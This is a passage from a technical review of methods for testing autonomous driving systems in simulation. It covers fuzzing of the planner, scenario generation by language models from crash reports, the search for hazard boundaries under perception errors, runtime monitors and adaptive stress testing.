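Each simulation took 3.6 minutes on average, so ten hours allowed only about 170 simulations. The paper reports one total per method and environment, without the variation between repeated searches, so a lucky start could explain part of the difference.

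The 13 violations AV-Fuzzer found fell into five types. In one, two cars drove side by side and Apollo perceived them as a single car in the next lane. Apollo kept accelerating and detected the other car too late. In another, a slow car drifted into Apollo's lane at 4.56 m/s while Apollo estimated its speed as zero. AV-Fuzzer can therefore expose perception errors, although its score does not measure them and its search does not vary light or weather.

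### Using the planner's code as a map

SimsV and AV-Fuzzer can both spend many runs on the same few parts of the control software. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) used the structure of Apollo 7.0's planner to spread tests more widely. The planner assigns every moment to one of 14 situations, such as following a lane or turning left at a traffic light, and applies different rules to each situation. The code allows 80 transitions between situations, including staying in the same one, and the researchers could test 30 of them. They combined these 30 with the behaviour of one other vehicle travelling in the same direction, then used a genetic algorithm to vary that vehicle's position, speed and manoeuvres.

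SafePlanner reported 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 tests, and the researchers traced them to 15 causes. At most 113 of the 520 were collisions. In the others, the car stood still for too long, missed its destination or failed to make an emergency stop or pull over. In one example, Apollo allowed a lane change only if the lane centres were less than 3.8 m apart. They were 3.88 m apart, so the car never reached the lane it needed. The researchers patched four of the causes, and those failures disappeared without apparent side effects.

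SafePlanner looks for the causes of failures in the planner and does not separately check the object list. Kim and colleagues do not state an assumption about perception, but one of the collisions they report suggests that it was imperfect. Apollo detected a stopped vehicle reliably only from about 20 m away. Maximum braking would have stopped the car in about 6.5 m, but the planner's path optimisation, which favours comfort, prevented the car from braking that hard. Kim and colleagues classify this as a planning error, which is reasonable because 20 m was enough distance to stop. If detection came later, the same planner fault could look like a perception failure.

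### What language models add

The methods described so far vary scenarios that someone has designed. Crash reports describe combinations that a designer might not think of, and a language model can turn their text into scenarios. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, started with 2,295 crashes of automated vehicles reported to NHTSA. They kept the 235 that had a readable description and simple movements, and sorted these into 20 groups to avoid near-duplicates. GPT-5.2 then wrote a short description for each group, converted it into simulator settings and adjusted the settings to bring the vehicles closer together.

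In 17 of the 20 scenarios, the road type, vehicle movements and presence of roadworks were all as intended. Two had the other vehicle moving in the wrong direction, and one had roadworks that should not have been there. The adjustment reduced the smallest gap in 14 of the 16 scenarios that had not already caused a collision.

The system under test was a simple rule-based driver in the simulator MetaDrive, and it often hit traffic cones. All four scenarios that caused a collision before any adjustment contained roadworks, including the one where they were included by mistake. A badly translated report can therefore still reveal a weakness in the driver, but the scenario no longer represents the recorded crash. The model also invented details missing from reports and replaced crashes that the test setup could not reproduce. Parashar and Fan left tests of camera-based driving to future work.

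In *Txt2Sce*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025) checked their scenarios more thoroughly. They used the language model DeepSeek to convert California accident reports into OpenSCENARIO, a standard file format that several simulators can run. DeepSeek identified the number and type of other road users correctly in about 97% of cases, their positions in 88% and their sequences of movements in 90%. The researchers corrected the errors by hand, used a program to check that each file followed the format, and ran the files in CARLA. Three of them then compared each simulation with its report. All 33 starting scenarios ran, and 31 matched their reports. The other two had mistimed movements.

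They expanded these 33 into 4,373 scenarios by varying elements such as the weather, other vehicles and obstacles. After removing some similar ones, they ran 1,832 on Autoware, another open-source driving system, and found 179 collisions. The scenarios form a tree in which each child adds one element to its parent. If the parent is safe and the child crashes, the added element is the first thing to investigate. However, the tests leave out rear-end collisions, a very common kind of accident whose removal had cut the original 387 reports to 180.

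Language models can also generate variations of a known failure. In *Bug2Scenario*, the model only proposes changes. Fixed rules turn them into a scenario, and people judge the result from the simulation records, so a plausible description doesn't count as evidence. In one case, a model that knew only that the original failure was a collision produced a scenario in which the car ran a red light instead. When the model was also given the cause, the share of scenarios that preserved it rose by 6.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. With borderline cases included, the increase was 10.6 points and statistically significant.

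*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) uses a language model to refine scenarios that target perception. Its simulator, HighwayEnv, has no perception module, so the test alters the positions and speeds that the car receives. Each scenario runs once with the alteration and once without.

### Repeated failures and unrealistic traffic

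AV-Fuzzer's restarts helped it find five types of violation in its first 20 hours, but another 180 hours of searching found 46 more violations and no new types. AutoFuzz, described in the industry review *From Research to Practice* (2026), trains a neural network during the search to favour scenarios likely to cause new kinds of traffic violation.

Sorting failures by cause is more informative than measuring the distance between their parameters. Manual analysis grouped SafePlanner's 520 cases into 15 problems, when they might otherwise have looked like 520 separate ones. This analysis takes time, and the groups depend on what the analysts count as one cause.

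Mutation can also produce traffic that no one would meet on a road. AV-Fuzzer can give other vehicles target speeds of up to 41 m/s (148 km/h), and SimsV can place a pedestrian almost anywhere near the car. SimsV prevents obstacles from overlapping, allows at most 15 and makes them follow traffic rules. SafePlanner starts the other vehicle at a safe distance and speed so that no crash is inevitable from the start. These limits remove impossible scenes but do not show how likely the rest are. Starting from crash reports helps, because something similar has happened at least once, but only if later mutations do not change the situation too much.

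### Old software and unequal budgets

Most of these results concern old software. SafePlanner appeared in 2026 but tested Apollo 7.0, which Baidu released in December 2021. AV-Fuzzer, SimsV and Ebadi and colleagues used the LGSVL simulator, which Ji and colleagues note has not been actively maintained since 2022. SafePlanner used a variant of it, SORA-SVL. Standard scenario files make it easier to move tests to a maintained simulator, but testers still have to repeat the tests on each new version of the driving system.

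The studies also differ in what they count and how much simulation they use:

| Study | Main budget | What it compared |
|---|---|---|
| Ebadi and colleagues | 200 runs of about 10 s | random testing |
| Pham and colleagues | 1,200 runs of 5 s, then selected longer runs | two scores of its own |
| *AV-FUZZER* | 20 hours per method | random testing and adaptive stress testing |
| Kim and colleagues | 20,635 tests; 9 hours per method for the comparison | random testing and two reduced versions |
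| Ji and colleagues | 1,832 runs | no other method |

SafePlanner's nine-hour comparison shows why raw totals are misleading. The full version found ten distinct faults and random testing found four, a 2.5-to-1 advantage that is far less impressive than 520 hazardous behaviours might suggest. Removing either the planned scenarios or the genetic algorithm reduced the count to seven, so both contributed. The comparison does not show whether AV-Fuzzer would have found more or fewer faults in the same nine hours.

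Industry engineers consulted for *From Research to Practice* found AutoFuzz promising, but noted the lack of a common framework for comparing such methods. Many of their own scenarios were recordings they could not freely modify, so a fuzzer had little to mutate.

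## Searching over scenarios and perception failures at the same time

In the stopping example, how long perception can safely miss the pedestrian depends on the distance D at which she first becomes visible. At 15 m/s, the longest harmless lapse is

t = (D − 20.6 m) / (15 m/s)

where 20.6 m is the car's stopping distance. This line is a hazard boundary, the border between combinations of scenario and perception behaviour that are safe and those that are not. The boundary moves with speed. If she appears at 30 m, the car can tolerate a lapse of 0.6 s at 15 m/s, but almost 2 s at 10 m/s.

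A complete driving system has no such formula, and its boundary depends on dozens of parameters. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) looks for that boundary with a tool called MLCSHE (ML Component Safety Hazard Envelope). The tool makes up the detector's output instead of running a detector, and searches for outputs that would be dangerous in a particular scenario, whichever network produced them. Retraining the network therefore doesn't invalidate the results, nor does it invalidate Dreossi and colleagues' region of uncertainty. But MLCSHE also tries errors between "always right" and "always wrong", such as the late detection that their method can miss.

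It makes sense to vary scenarios and perception failures together because the harm a failure does can depend on the scenario. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes a model of driving in which a given probability of perception failure was more harmful on open road than at intersections when the car was fast, but the reverse was true when it was slow.

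### Two populations that are scored together

MLCSHE describes a scenario with seven values: the road's curve and length, the start and end points, the density of pedestrians, the time of day and the weather. A detector output contains up to two objects, each described by 11 values. These are a label (vehicle or pedestrian), the times when the object appears and disappears, and the four coordinates of its box in the camera image at each of those times. MLCSHE linearly interpolates the box between them. A complete test therefore has 7 + 2 × 11 = 29 dimensions.

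Cooperative co-evolution splits the 29 values into two populations, here scenarios and detector outputs, and breeds each separately, whereas an ordinary genetic algorithm would treat the values as one list. Neither population can be scored alone, because a simulation needs both a scenario and a detector output. MLCSHE therefore pairs each scenario with several detector outputs, simulates every pair, and gives the scenario the best score among its pairs. It scores the detector outputs in the same way. Averaging the scores instead could lead the search to discard a scenario that is dangerous with only one kind of error.

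Each simulation takes about five minutes, and pairing ten scenarios with ten detector outputs in every possible way takes 100 simulations. To reduce this number after the first generation, MLCSHE keeps an archive of at most three partners from each population. The archive contains the partner with the best score and others chosen at random, provided that they differ enough from those already in it. If each scenario is paired only with the archived outputs and each output only with the archived scenarios, a generation of this size needs at most 60 simulations. The random partners keep the search from concentrating on one type of danger.

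### Measuring the distance to a blurred boundary

Two almost identical tests can end differently because CARLA moves its pedestrians at random and because other networks in the car may react very differently to slightly different bounding boxes. Riccio and Tonella's earlier method, DeepJanus, looks for pairs of similar inputs where one passes and the other fails. Sharifi and colleagues object that such a pair doesn't necessarily mark a boundary, since it can also occur in a region that is almost entirely safe.

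They instead define the boundary by probability, calling a region unsafe if the share of its tests that violate the requirement exceeds a threshold p_th. With p_th = 0.05, for instance, a random test from an unsafe region has more than a 5% chance of violating the requirement.

To estimate how close a test is to the edge of such a region, MLCSHE looks at its neighbourhood, meaning all the tests simulated so far that lie within a fixed distance of it. If u of these n tests were unsafe, the estimated share is p̂ = u/n. With few neighbours this estimate is unreliable, so the tool calculates a Wilson interval, a confidence interval for proportions:

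(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The fitness is the distance from the threshold to the farther end of the interval, scaled so that it lies between 0 and 1:

fitness = max(|upper end − p_th|, |lower end − p_th|) / max(p_th, 1 − p_th)

The search tries to make this number as small as possible. In the paper's example, the threshold is 0.05 and two tests have intervals of 0.1 ± 0.05 and 0.5 ± 0.1:

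| Interval for the unsafe share | Farther end | Distance from 0.05 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.95 = 0.105 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 / 0.95 = 0.579 |

The test with a fitness of 0.105 is closer to the boundary. The other is far inside the unsafe region, where about half of the tests fail.

Fitness also depends on how many neighbours a test has. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and 10% of the neighbours are unsafe. With 2 unsafe neighbours out of 20, the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.30 and the fitness is 0.22. With 20 out of 200, the interval runs from 0.07 to 0.15 and the fitness is 0.055. The search can therefore improve a promising test's fitness by running more tests near it.

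The Wilson interval assumes that the neighbours are independent draws, but MLCSHE's search generates them from one another and favours those near the boundary. The estimated share may be wrong by more than the interval indicates. It is also a share of the tests in a region, not of real drives, so 10% doesn't mean that the car would fail one drive in ten.

### The experiment with Pylot

Sharifi and colleagues tested Pylot, an open-source driving system that was among the best on CARLA's public leaderboard at the time. The search supplied the output of Pylot's camera-based obstacle detector, while Pylot's prediction, planning and control software drove the car through simulated city traffic. A test was unsafe if the car came within 1.5 m of the vehicle ahead. With a larger minimum distance, ordinary stops at traffic lights would have counted as violations.

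The researchers compared MLCSHE with random search and with a genetic algorithm that evolved all 29 values together. Each method had ten runs of 1,300 simulations, which took 75 days of computing in total. They set p_th to 0.1 and counted distinct boundary solutions. A test counted if its fitness was below a closeness threshold and it differed from every other counted test by more than a distance threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average count per run.

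| Closeness threshold | Distance threshold | MLCSHE | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.1 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 39.6 | 37.2 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.1 | 166.8 | 66.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 57.5 | 18.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.3 | 17.9 | 8.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.20 | 0.1 | 315.4 | 94.1 | 19.0 |

At a closeness threshold of 0.10, MLCSHE found more than twice as many solutions as the genetic algorithm, regardless of how different the solutions had to be from each other. It was slower at first because its first generation simulates every possible pair, but it was clearly ahead after using a fifth of the simulation budget. It was still finding new solutions when the budget ran out, while the genetic algorithm had levelled off.

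The Wilson formula explains much of the rest of the table. With 95% intervals, a fitness of 0.03 takes about 470 tests in one neighbourhood, more than a third of the 1,300-test budget. The genetic algorithm reached it by repeatedly testing the same area, and Sharifi and colleagues consider its few solutions too narrow for a safety monitor. No method could have reached a fitness of 0.01, because even with all 1,300 tests in a single neighbourhood, the best possible value would have been about 0.018.

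Random search, by contrast, spreads its tests so widely that few have enough neighbours for a narrow interval, so a test could lie on the boundary and still not count. The average of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of how many boundary points random search hit.

The loosest thresholds are hard to interpret for another reason. At 0.10, the whole interval must lie between 1% and 19%, which is possible only if some neighbours were unsafe. At 0.20, it can extend from 0 to 28%, so a test with ten simulations in its neighbourhood and no violations would count as close to the boundary. The 315.4 solutions may include many from well inside the safe region, so the 166.8 at the stricter threshold are the better measure.

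Settings may also have influenced the comparison. The researchers tuned MLCSHE on two standard benchmark problems and chose a mutation rate of 100%. For the genetic algorithm, they used recommended values from the literature, including a mutation rate of 1%. That low rate could help explain why the genetic algorithm stayed in one area, though they report that higher rates made it behave more like random search in preliminary tests. Because they didn't tune both methods in the same way, it is unclear how much of MLCSHE's advantage comes from having two populations.

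### Impossible errors and missing ones

In early trials, the search could choose every box at every time step, and the resulting objects jumped around the image without a consistent direction. Sharifi and colleagues introduced linear interpolation to prevent this. Interpolated boxes move smoothly, but not always correctly. For example, if a camera with a 90° field of view and an image 800 pixels wide approaches a car 1.8 m wide at constant speed, the car's true box grows from 18 to 72 pixels wide as the distance falls from 40 m to 10 m. Halfway through, at 25 m, the true width is 29 pixels, but interpolation gives 45, the width the car would have at 16 m. The search can't reproduce even a perfect detector's output here.

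MLCSHE also can't reproduce flickering. Each object appears once, disappears once and keeps its label throughout, so representing a single gap in a track or a single change of label takes both available objects. The Uber car in Tempe changed the pedestrian's label many times in under five seconds, an error that MLCSHE's search can't cover. The boxes' movements are also set in advance. If the car brakes, a real detector's box for the vehicle ahead grows more slowly, but the preset box keeps growing as planned.

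The search can also generate errors that no detector would make, such as a pedestrian box that moves across the sky. Nascimento and colleagues instead injected only six plausible types of error. Sharifi and colleagues argue that it is hard to know in advance which errors a detector will never make, and that such errors are "not an issue" because the car will never encounter them.

This is a reasonable defence of the final list of dangerous combinations, since entries that never match do little harm in a monitor. But the search still uses simulations on impossible errors that it could have used on possible ones, and impossible errors also count towards the unsafe share in a neighbourhood. The defence also doesn't address the errors that a real detector can make but interpolation leaves out, which the search will never test. Developers could deal with part of this by comparing the dangerous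 outputs with recordings of their own detector, the same data they would need to fit a perception error model.

The results are also hard to learn from. Sharifi and colleagues say that explaining why an output is dangerous in one scenario but not another would require a detailed study of how the rest of the system uses it. They maintain that the violations are still real because the complete system produced them in simulation. However, the requirement covers only the gap to the vehicle ahead, so a run in which the car hit a pedestrian would count as safe if that gap stayed above 1.5 m.

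### Boundaries that engineers can plot

In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) measure boundaries along one factor at a time instead of searching a high-dimensional space. In one of their CARLA tests, two parked cars leave a corridor that narrows in 12 steps from 3.64 m to zero. For each width, they estimate the probability that the driving system attempts to pass and the probability that it passes without contact. The boundary for each probability is the width at which it crosses one half. They run every width several times because a fixed random seed doesn't reproduce a run in their setup. MLCSHE, by contrast, simulates each combination only once and relies on neighbouring combinations.

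The curves showed differences that CARLA's usual driving score obscured. At widths too narrow for the car, the system TFv6 stopped in all 12 runs and averaged 39.1 points. SimLingo hit the parked cars in all 12 but averaged 52.2, because the score rewards progress along the route.

These tests contain no injected perception errors. But an engineer could vary the duration of a missed detection instead of the corridor's width, and estimate how many seconds the planner can tolerate, with an uncertainty range. A plot like this covers only one scenario, so a wider search is still needed to find the scenarios worth plotting. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) describes a search that varies only the scenario and directs simulations to parts of the parameter space that contain both safe and hazardous results.

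### Later searches that combine two kinds of change

*Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2024) also evolves two populations together, one of scenarios and one of changes to those scenarios. Each change has an expected effect on the car's behaviour, such as slowing down when fog reduces visibility. The method runs each scenario with and without the change and looks for behaviour that contradicts the expectation, which can reveal a weakness before it causes a collision. In CARLA, it found more severe and more varied contradictions than the baselines, and experts judged most of them to be real safety risks. However, the second population changes only the simulated world, so any perception errors come from the system's own networks and are not searched over directly.

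*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (July 2026) presents CREAD, a tester that combines traffic with faulty perception and divides the work among three software agents. The first writes a scenario that specifies the traffic and the viewing conditions, such as fog or night, and a program translates those conditions into perception errors. The second applies fixed rules to compare the runs with and without these errors. The third, an orchestrator, chooses which scenarios to vary next, using results that all three agents store in a shared record.

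The researchers ran 50 iterations of each version on a highway and at a roundabout:

| Version | Failures per 100 scenarios, highway | Failures per 100 scenarios, roundabout | Collision rate, highway | Collision rate, roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agents with a shared record | 52 | 52 | 13.0% | 15.7% |
| Scenario writer and rule-based checker, not sharing results | 14 | 58 | 2.0% | 11.5% |
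| Scenario writer alone | 12 | 38 | 0.8% | 6.8% |

Sharing results helped greatly on the highway. At the roundabout it led to slightly fewer failures but more collisions. If each iteration tested one scenario, the difference between 52 and 58 is only three failures, which could easily be chance.

The "failures" include near misses, leaving the lane, speeding and "perception faults", which are dangerous differences between the true and the perceived state. CREAD creates those differences itself, so they don't show a weakness in the car. The paper also doesn't report how many of the failures disappeared in the run without perception errors, which is the comparison that would link them to perception.

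The experiments use HighwayEnv, a lightweight traffic simulator, with a simple rule-based program driving the car. This setup was chosen for quick comparisons between ways of organising a search, and the failures are not presented as typical of real driving systems. CREAD looks for failures rather than the boundary where they begin, so a monitor could not use its results to determine how large an error the car can tolerate.

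### Using a boundary while the car is driving

A runtime monitor checks a system during operation and triggers a fallback when it predicts danger. In the MLCSHE paper, Sharifi and colleagues propose building one from the hazard boundary, but leave this to future work. The monitor would compare the current situation and detector output with the dangerous combinations found in simulation. The fallback could be a simpler but more trustworthy component, or a manoeuvre that brings the car to what the engineering association SAE calls a minimal risk condition. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes SAE's definition of this condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash.

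The greatest difficulty is that the car, unlike the simulator, has no access to the true scenario. If the detector misses a vehicle, its output looks the same as on an empty road. The monitor therefore needs other evidence, but *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) observes that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks that could provide it. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, compare the outputs of different modules, such as the obstacles found by lidar and by the camera. In simulated tests with Apollo, their monitors detected failures early enough to stop the car before an accident, typically with less than 5 ms of computation. Such checks can't detect an error that all the sensors share.

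Safety engineers usually don't let a monitor rely on the learned components it supervises, which limits its performance. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which the monitor can use those components' outputs without losing its safety guarantee.

After a monitor flags a possible perception error, the system still has to determine whether the error matters. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) constructs an alternative version of the surroundings that is consistent with the suspected failure, and calculates how much riskier the car's plan would be in that version. On recorded driving data, this doubled the best competing method's F1 score, which accounts for both missed dangers and false alarms. A hazard boundary could also be used to determine whether an error matters, with most of the computation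 done in advance.

The monitor would also have to work with incomplete information, because each MLCSHE result describes a detector's output over an entire run, whereas a monitor has only the output so far. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) trained neural networks to forecast three seconds ahead. They used simulations of an aircraft taxiing along a runway and a car keeping its lane, not boundary points from MLCSHE. The networks predict a range of outcomes, so the monitor can act on a typical forecast or a pessimistic one.

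The aircraft's heading was required to stay within 5° of the centreline. The best network's median forecast predicted 62% of violations, and 80% of its alarms were correct. Its most pessimistic forecast predicted 93%, but only 31% of its alarms were correct. Heading violations occurred in about a fifth of the test scenarios. Real dangers on the road are far rarer, so a larger share of alarms would be false. The monitor also received the aircraft's true recent deviation from the centreline, which on a runway can come from GPS. The equivalent for a pedestrian would be the true distance to her, which a faulty detector fails to report.

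False alarms, like ghost objects, can make the car brake needlessly. A monitor described in *LSRE* (2025) raised false alarms in 8.29% of frames during half an hour of normal driving in CARLA. Filtering out brief alarms reduced this to 0.98%, or about 18 seconds in total. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a monitor that predicted only one or two steps ahead reacted too late, but extending its horizon from one step to six raised the share of wrongly rejected actions from 1% to 11%.

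The fallback needs testing as well. In *Dual Stress* (2026), braking fully as soon as the monitor raised an alarm prevented 82 of 85 simulated collisions. The researchers had not yet tried the same braking at moments without an alarm, so it isn't clear how much the timing of the alarms contributed. Full braking can also be the wrong response, as in the earlier example of the pedestrian who steps out after 2.5 s.

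## Finding the most likely failures and estimating how often they occur

The searches described so far can show that a car can crash, but not how likely the crash is. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes falsification, which looks for any failure, from finding the most likely failure and estimating the total probability of failure. The last two tasks also need a model of how often each disturbance occurs, such as a perception error or a pedestrian's sudden turn. The total probability of failure matters when someone has to decide whether to accept or certify a system.

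The most likely failure may account for little of the total probability of failure. Suppose the most likely way for a car to hit a crossing pedestrian has a probability of one in a million, and 1,000 other ways each have a probability of one in ten million. The total probability of hitting the pedestrian is 1.01 in 10,000, and fixing the most likely failure reduces it only to 1 in 10,000.

### Adaptive stress testing

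Adaptive stress testing, first used to test aircraft collision avoidance systems, searches for the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) explains why probability matters for cars too. An oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment, so a search for any collision will find an unavoidable one that hardly ever happens.

The method treats the test as a Markov decision process, a standard description of a series of decisions. At each step an agent chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, which depends only on the present state and the action. The agent here is the search program, and its actions are the disturbances x₁, x₂, … that it applies at each time step. The car under test belongs to the environment. The agent's reward is

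- log p(xₜ) for each step before the run ends, where p(xₜ) is the probability of the disturbance
- 0 on reaching a failure
- a large penalty if the run ends without one

If the disturbances are independent, adding their log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities, so the failure with the highest total reward is also the most probable. For example, a crash that requires three errors, each with probability 0.1, scores 3 × ln 0.1 = −6.9. The search ranks it below a crash that requires one error with probability 0.01, which scores ln 0.01 = −4.6.

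Lee and colleagues solve the problem with Monte Carlo tree search. The program builds a tree of disturbance sequences, extending the branches with the highest reward so far and occasionally trying less-explored ones. It chooses only the random number generator's seed at each step and can return to a situation by replaying the same seeds, so it doesn't need to know the simulator's internal state. The alternative is deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which disturbance to apply in each state.

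A variant runs two versions of a system side by side and searches for the most likely case in which only one fails. Lee and colleagues used it to compare a new aircraft system with its predecessor. The method would work equally well for a retrained perception network, because it searches directly for failures that the old network did not cause.

### The crosswalk experiment

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to cars in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*. A simulated car approaches a crosswalk at 25 mph (11 m/s). At each step, the search chooses each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of position and speed. The driver is a modified Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for following traffic at a safe distance. The modified version treats the nearest pedestrian on the road as the vehicle ahead.

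The reward for each step replaces log p(xₜ) with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of values is from their expected values, taking their normal spread into account. A run without a collision is penalised 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end. The distance penalty shows whether the search is getting closer to a collision.

| Scenario | Simulated steps, tree search | Simulated steps, reinforcement learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, reinforcement learning |
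|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting 2 m from the middle of the car's lane | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, starting 4 m away | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Reinforcement learning found likelier collisions than tree search did in all three scenarios. This was partly because tree search could not reduce the measurement errors exactly to zero, and many tiny errors added up over a long run.

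The difference in the number of steps is less clear. Koren and colleagues report that reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the steps that tree search did, but in the second scenario it needed 43%. They also multiplied the average number of steps in a tree search by 100 to represent the repetitions needed for a reliable result. A single tree search in the second scenario found a collision after about 18,500 steps, far fewer than reinforcement learning took to converge.

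The second scenario exposed a weakness, because the car ignored pedestrians until they stepped onto the road. In the other two scenarios, the pedestrian was at fault. Measurement errors contributed little to the most likely collisions, so the experiment is better evidence about the driving rule than about unreliable perception.

### Unavoidable and repeated failures

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) identifies two problems with the original reward. The search tends to find collisions that the car could not have avoided, and it tends to find the same kind repeatedly. In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, the search returned 25 failures, and in all of them a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped.

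To address the repetition, they gave the search a bonus for each failure that depended on how far its paths were from those of the failures already found. The 25 failures then included more types:

| Type of failure | Original reward | With a bonus for being different |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| One car comes too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

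Most of the failures were still the pedestrian's doing. A separate change dealt with responsibility, using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that define safe distances and the proper response when a distance becomes too short. With no reaction time and equal braking limits, as in this experiment, the safe distance behind another road user is

d = (v₁² − v₂²) / 2a

where v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ that of the road user ahead and a the braking deceleration. At 11.1 m/s and 6.9 m/s², a car needs 9 m to a pedestrian who is not moving along the road. The search earned the full reward only if the car had responded improperly for a large enough share of the run.

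With the original reward, the car was not at fault in most of the collisions. With the new reward, it behaved improperly in every run the search produced, and in most of those runs it did so for more than a quarter of the time. In one example, measurement errors made the car drive into a pedestrian without stopping, which is the kind of failure that a test of unreliable perception should find.

### Simulated rain on real lidar data

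*How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) defines failure as an error in tracking another vehicle or predicting its motion, rather than as a collision. Its search alters the lidar points that a detection network receives until one of these errors occurs.

A small experiment with one vehicle shows why it helps to search over a whole sequence. Each laser point on the vehicle had an independent 10% chance of disappearing, so each additional missing point made a disturbance nine times less likely. The search began by removing points at every step and eventually found that removing 15 points at a single step was enough to make the detector misjudge the vehicle's heading by almost 180°. The software then predicted that the vehicle would drive the opposite way. A competing method, which repeatedly removes the points that matter most to the detector, removed 112 points.

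The larger experiment used 123 clear-weather scenes from nuScenes. A physical model of rain removed some points, shifted others and added reflections from raindrops. Tracking failed if the software lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 m. Prediction failed if the five most confident predictions all ended more than 15 m from the vehicle's true position. Tree search and random sampling of the rain each had 2,000 attempts per scene.

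| Method | Disturbance | Scenes with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the most important points | targeted removal | 69.1% |
| Adaptive stress testing | heavy rain (20 to 40 mm/h) | 51.2% |
| Random sampling | heavy rain | 25.1% |
| Adaptive stress testing | lighter rain (5 to 15 mm/h) | 31.7% |
| Random sampling | lighter rain | 22.1% |
| Adaptive stress testing, prediction failures only | lighter rain | 29.3% |
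| Random sampling, prediction failures only | lighter rain | 21.9% |

The targeted method found failures in the most scenes, but its disturbances don't resemble weather. It also took 200 minutes per scene, compared with 90 for stress testing and 60 for random sampling. Stress testing used 50% more time than random sampling, so part of its lead in lighter rain might disappear if both had equal time. Its lead in heavy rain is probably too large for the extra time to explain.

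When tracking and prediction failures both counted, every failure found was in tracking, because the software lost vehicles before it could mispredict them. With tracking failures excluded, one run made a car driving straight ahead at a traffic light appear to turn into the ego vehicle's lane. A real ego vehicle might brake hard in response, but these were open-loop tests on recordings, so no car reacted. The percentages give the share of scenes in which at least one of many attempts caused a failure, not the probability of failure.

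### A commercial truck planner

Most work on adaptive stress testing used simple driver models. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulations, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the truck receives the wrong position for that vehicle at each step. The Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40.1% of random simulations. The commercial planner did not crash in any of 2,000, but at 95% confidence its crash rate could still be as high as about one in 670 runs.

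Researchers have compared stress testing with diffusion-based failure sampling, a method introduced in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024). The method starts with random error sequences and keeps the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together. It then uses these to train a diffusion model, a type of neural network that turns random numbers into new examples resembling its training data. The model generates the next set of sequences, and the cycle repeats with increasingly dangerous errors.

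After training, stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, while the diffusion method caused one in only nine of 300. But the diffusion method's failures were far more probable and more varied. Stress testing kept repeating one pattern, which even included a needless shift of the vehicle's perceived position to the right before the leftward shift that caused the crash.

The method was designed to find the most likely failure but did worse on likelihood, partly because of the penalty for a run without a collision. The larger the penalty, the more probability the search gives up to reach a collision. In preliminary tests, a penalty of 10,000 produced collisions in 96% of runs, while a penalty of 1,000 produced fewer (72%) but much more probable ones.

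Warner and colleagues classify four of the nine collisions as unavoidable because the truck would have needed to brake harder than 7 m/s². But the required braking exceeded that limit only 0.23 s before impact on average, and the time to collision had fallen below 1.5 s more than two seconds before impact. Earlier braking might have prevented some of these four crashes, so the planner may be at fault in more than five of the nine.

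The error model is a normal distribution whose spread grows with distance, reaching 2 m along the road for a vehicle 50 m away. Warner and colleagues treat it as an upper limit that any acceptable sensor must meet, not as a measurement of any sensor, and argue that a truck with a better sensor should be at least as safe. The limit applies to the size of the errors, but not to how long real perception may err in the same direction.

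### What plain sampling costs

The direct way to estimate a failure probability μ is to draw disturbances at random from p, run N simulations and count the failures. The standard error of the resulting share is √(μ(1 − μ)/N). Divided by μ, this gives a relative error of about

1 / √(Nμ)

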